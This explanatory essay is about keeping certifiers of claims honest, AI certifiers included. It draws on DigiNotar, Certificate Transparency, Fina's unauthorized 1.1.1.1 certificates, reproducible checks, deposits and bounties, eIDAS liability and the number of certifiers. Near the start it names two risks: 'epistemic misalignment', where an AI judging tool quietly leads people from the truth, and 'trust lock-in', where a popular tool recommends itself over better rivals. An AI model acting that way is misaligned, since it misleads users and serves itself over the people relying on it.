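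Without known answers, developers may use AI systems to judge other AI systems. Forethought asks how to ensure that small errors in the first system shrink rather than grow. Suppose each new certifier learns from the previous one's verdicts, corrects half of the errors it inherits and adds new errors on 2% of claims. Its error rate settles at 4%. If it corrects only a tenth of the inherited errors, the rate climbs towards 20%. The developers would need known answers to tell which was happening.

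Forethought calls the resulting danger epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool leads people away from the truth and nobody notices. Forethought says it has no clear picture of the solution. For such claims, a certifier can honestly vouch for narrower things, such as whether the quoted sources exist or whether a recommendation stays the same when the question is reworded.

Forethought also warns of trust lock-in, where a tool that became popular early keeps its position by recommending itself over better rivals. Forethought therefore favours tools that outsiders can inspect. It suggests that less wealthy organisations with better incentives could publish evaluations of other people's tools, since building good tools may take a lot of computing power.

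### DigiNotar and public logs

The DigiNotar break-in left traces dating from 17 June 2011 and went undetected for more than a month, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* recounts. The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates for 344 domain names. With a false certificate for google.com, someone who controlled part of the network could pose as Google and read users' email. ENISA reports that investigators suspected a large attack of this kind on people in Iran.

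De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* explains that the intruder deleted the company's log files, so nobody can establish how many false certificates there were. Browser makers couldn't list them all, so they had to reject every certificate DigiNotar had ever issued, and the company went bankrupt.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Diginotar Quantitative Analysis ("Black Tulip")* (2011) urges caution about the often-reported figure of 300,000 victims of the attack. The figure comes from browsers' requests to check whether the false Google certificate was still valid. These requests are an imprecise count of people because several people can share an internet address, one person can use several addresses, and some browsers never send these requests.

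The breach led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by organisations other than the issuer. An issuer submits each certificate to a log and gets back a signed, timestamped promise to include it. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it has such promises from at least two logs. The log combines all its entries into a single hash, and anyone who kept an earlier hash can check that the log has only added entries since. These records would survive if an intruder deleted the issuer's own files.

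A log accepts a certificate without checking whether it is correct, and browsers will then trust even a false one. But the owner of the domain can search the logs and find a certificate it never requested. If the logs had existed in 2011, Google could have found the false google.com certificate soon after it was issued.

Public logs expose unauthorized certificates only if someone checks them. From February 2024 to August 2025, a Croatian issuer called Fina created twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare says it found no evidence of misuse and that Fina described the certificates as internal tests. The certificates were in public logs all along. Cloudflare runs such logs and alerts its customers to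 suspicious certificates, but its software didn't raise alerts for numerical addresses, and the company had left alerts off for some of its own domains because there were too many to review.

Outsiders noticed Fina's certificates before Cloudflare did. Cloudflare misfiled two private reports and began investigating only after Zhang (2025) reported the certificates publicly in *Incident Report*. Fina had revoked several of them within minutes of issuing them, but one from May 2025 stayed valid for more than three months. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because most of the software that looks up internet addresses doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs.

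Google wants to expose a false certificate for google.com, but in a log of claim certificates, a supplier would have no reason to report one that wrongly says its plant is safe. The inspectorate, competitors and buyers might report it if they read the log. A company may also object to publishing which suppliers it is investigating. The log could store only hashes of the claims, but then outsiders couldn't read the claims and spot mistakes.

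### Letting anyone repeat the check

Some designs try to remove the need for a trusted certifier. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) starts from marketplaces and consortia that set rules for which agents may join. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the owner of such a group follows its own rules. A body appointed to measure this would become a new authority that everyone has to trust. Kroehl calls this the oracle problem, after the term for a party that feeds outside facts into an automated system.

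Kroehl's answer is the Combined Evidence Protocol, which computes a single yes or no from published data. The result is yes only if all five conditions hold:

1. At least 31 days have passed since the operator published the thresholds, and no qualified participant has objected.
2. At least 101 participants rely on the rules and have passed a test for fake identities.
3. These participants belong to at least four independent groups.
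4. No participant holds more than 10% of the voting weight.
5. No group holds more than 33% of the weight.

Software works out the groups from who endorses whom, and merges participants whose endorsers largely overlap. An attacker who invents 101 companies would meet the second condition but probably fail the third, because the fake companies would tend to share endorsers. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation and should get the same answer.

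This removes the need to trust whoever does the arithmetic. However, the trust scores and the test for fake identities come from a registry that one company runs, and repeating a calculation doesn't reveal false data. The five conditions measure how widely and independently participants rely on the rules, so all five could hold for 101 independent companies that rely on a certifier whose verdicts are wrong.

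Kroehl works for MolTrust, the company that built the registry, and the evidence that the registry works also comes from MolTrust. The paper acknowledges that the registry holds only dozens of agents, that nobody has tested its thresholds against determined attackers, and that an independent security audit is still to come. In the first phase, only parties that have signed a data-processing agreement may repeat the calculation. So far only the five-condition calculation runs, and MolTrust has yet to build the register of participants that real use would require.

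june.kim's *Verifiable Knowledge*, an essay from June 2026, applies the idea to claims themselves. An agent wouldn't vouch for its claim but would attach a test that could refute it and that other agents can run with the same result. The essay rejects chains of signed assurances because one forged link breaks them, and chains of probabilities because these multiply towards zero. If every receiver can repeat the test, it doesn't matter how many agents passed the claim along.

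The essay cites a related proposal by Marchal and colleagues. Agents would state claims in a form that others could prove wrong, and would explain on request which tools they used and how they vetted their evidence, much as a scientific paper does in its methods section.

For the supplier, the attached test could be "fetch register entry 4417 for 12 March 2026; the claim is false if the result is anything but a pass". The purchasing agent could run it in seconds. But the producer chooses the test, and could choose one that almost any claim would survive, such as checking whether the page contains the word "pass". Someone still has to judge whether the test is good. A failed test also doesn't show what went wrong, as june.kim acknowledges. The plant may have failed its inspection, or the producer may have mistyped the entry number.

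Many claims have no test that another agent could repeat.

| Claim | Can another agent repeat the check? |
|---|---|
| 4% of the deliveries in this file were late | Yes |
| The register records a pass for plant 4417 | Yes, while the register stays online and unchanged |
| The inspector tested the fire doors on 12 March | No, the event is over |
| The company's confidential accounts show a profit | Only with access to the accounts |
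| This supplier suits us better than the other | No, it depends on what the buyer wants |

Even computations can be hard to repeat. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models. Some supplied material that could be run, but the researchers couldn't fully reproduce any of the studies. The survey adds that publishing code and data doesn't by itself reveal faults such as data leakage, where answers from the test set slip into the training data. A calculation with this fault can give the same wrong result each time it is repeated.

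### Deposits and bounties

Repeating a check costs money, and most agents would rather someone else did it. Suppose a check costs $1, finds every error, and earns $20 when it exposes a false certificate. If 4.5% of certificates are false, a check earns 90 cents on average, which is less than it costs, so nobody checks. Certifiers can then become careless. Designers of blockchain systems call this the verifier's dilemma.

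*It Takes Two* (2024) discusses a remedy in which the system plants errors at a known rate, so that checking pays even when nobody cheats. If one in twenty of the certificates offered for checking is a planted fake, the average return rises to about $1.86. This also shows what share of fakes each checker catches, which an auditor needs to know anyway. The planted errors must look like real mistakes and never reach a buyer who might act on them.

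The money can come from a deposit that the certifier loses if someone proves it wrong. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes claims that carry such a deposit and stay open to repeated challenges. If the successful challenger receives the whole deposit, checking pays when

deposit > cost of the check / probability that the certificate is false.

If 4.5% of certificates are false, the deposit must be about $22 for challengers to recover the cost of a $1 search of the register, and about $22,000 for a $1,000 visit to the plant. The certifier's expected loss of the deposit must also exceed any bribe. If a producer offers $1,000 for a false certificate and challengers expose one false certificate in five, the deposit must exceed $5,000.

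Paying only the first successful challenger creates two problems. If ten honest challengers each pay for a visit and have an equal chance of being first, the deposit must be ten times as large as for a single challenger for them to break even. A dishonest certifier might also have an accomplice challenge first and hand the deposit back. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) analyses mathematically whether a system can protect honest challengers from losses and also deter cheating when some challengers collude. It finds that, under realistic assumptions about who controls the order of challenges, designs with a single winner either can't provide the right incentives or can do so only within tight limits.

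Somebody also has to decide who is right in a dispute. Truebit, a blockchain system described in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), narrows disputed computations step by step, as in the ERC-8004 example, so that judges with very little computing power can settle them. A challenger who raises a false alarm pays for the wasted resources. A dispute over whether an inspector tested the fire doors can't be reduced to one step of arithmetic, so the judges would have to weigh evidence, and the buyer would have to trust them.

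A bounty works the same way, except that a sponsor offers the money to anyone who proves an error. An unclaimed bounty is some evidence that a certifier is reliable, provided the reward is large enough for people to have searched seriously.

### Legal liability

A court can order a certifier to pay for the harm it caused. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, points out that science's existing checks were designed for contributors whom others could question and punish, unlike AI agents. For certificates, the law would have to hold the company that runs the certifier responsible.

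The EU already does this for trust service providers, which issue things like electronic signatures, timestamps and website certificates. The eIDAS regulation of 2014 makes providers liable for damage they cause, intentionally or negligently, by failing to meet its obligations. Normally the injured party has to prove the intent or negligence. For "qualified" providers, which have official approval, the law presumes it unless the provider proves otherwise. A provider can limit its liability by telling customers in advance what its service is not suitable for, if third parties can also recognise those limits.

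Qualified providers also need sufficient funds or insurance, and an accredited body must audit them at least every two years. The providers pay for these audits, so their auditors may be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat were.

A 2024 amendment added electronic attestations of attributes, including attributes of objects. A signed statement that plant 4417 passed its inspection might count as one, but it is less clear that a probability of 0.955 would. Negligence would also be hard to prove from a single false claim, since a certifier that states 0.955 admits that some of its certificates will be wrong. A long record is better evidence. Out of 200 such certificates, about nine should be false, and an honest certifier would have less than one chance in 500 of issuing 20 or more false ones.

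The law could instead make the certifier pay for every false certificate, careful or not. For every 1,000 reports, the certifier in the example issues 660 certificates, of which 30 are false and would cost buyers $40,000 each. It would have to charge about $1,800 per certificate to cover this, nearly all of the $2,000 that a buyer saves on a safe plant. If it halved its false acceptance rate, the cost per certificate would fall to about $930. Full liability would give certifiers a strong reason to improve, but few could afford it for purchases like this one unless they were already very accurate.

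### Many certifiers or a few

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against using AI, backed by law, as a central judge of misinformation. It favors many human intermediaries who challenge one another, with AI as only one more participant. Computer scientists can test only a small sample of a central system's decisions, so they depend on public argument to find the rest of its mistakes, and the system may weaken that argument by suppressing or downgrading claims it classifies as false. Basing the system on expert consensus doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to decide which consensus counts.

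The paper is about public debate, where people can reply to a judgement they think is wrong. Agents that exchange claims in bulk would need rival certifiers to publish their verdicts and look for each other's errors. Having several certifiers also makes it easier to drop a bad one. The DigiNotar breach disrupted the Dutch government's online services because they depended on that one company's certificates.

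The web also provides the best argument for having few certifiers. A browser accepts a certificate for any site from any issuer it trusts, so, as Cloudflare says, a single rogue issuer can put everyone at risk. If each certifier has a 1% chance per year of a serious breach, and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is about 5% with five certifiers and 63% with a hundred. This danger comes from accepting any one certifier's word, and if the buyer required two certifiers to agree, an intruder would have to break into both.

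A small number of certifiers also makes checking easier. If auditors can check whether 10,000 certified claims are true, they can examine 2,000 from each of five certifiers and estimate each one's share of false certificates to within about one percentage point. With a hundred certifiers, they can examine only 100 claims from each, and the margin grows to about four percentage points.

For brake parts, a short list of accredited certifiers is therefore better, provided the certifiers publish their verdicts where anyone can challenge them. Buyers don't all need the same list. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Apple, Mozilla, Android and Chrome did not, so the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 couldn't have deceived people using those products with default settings.
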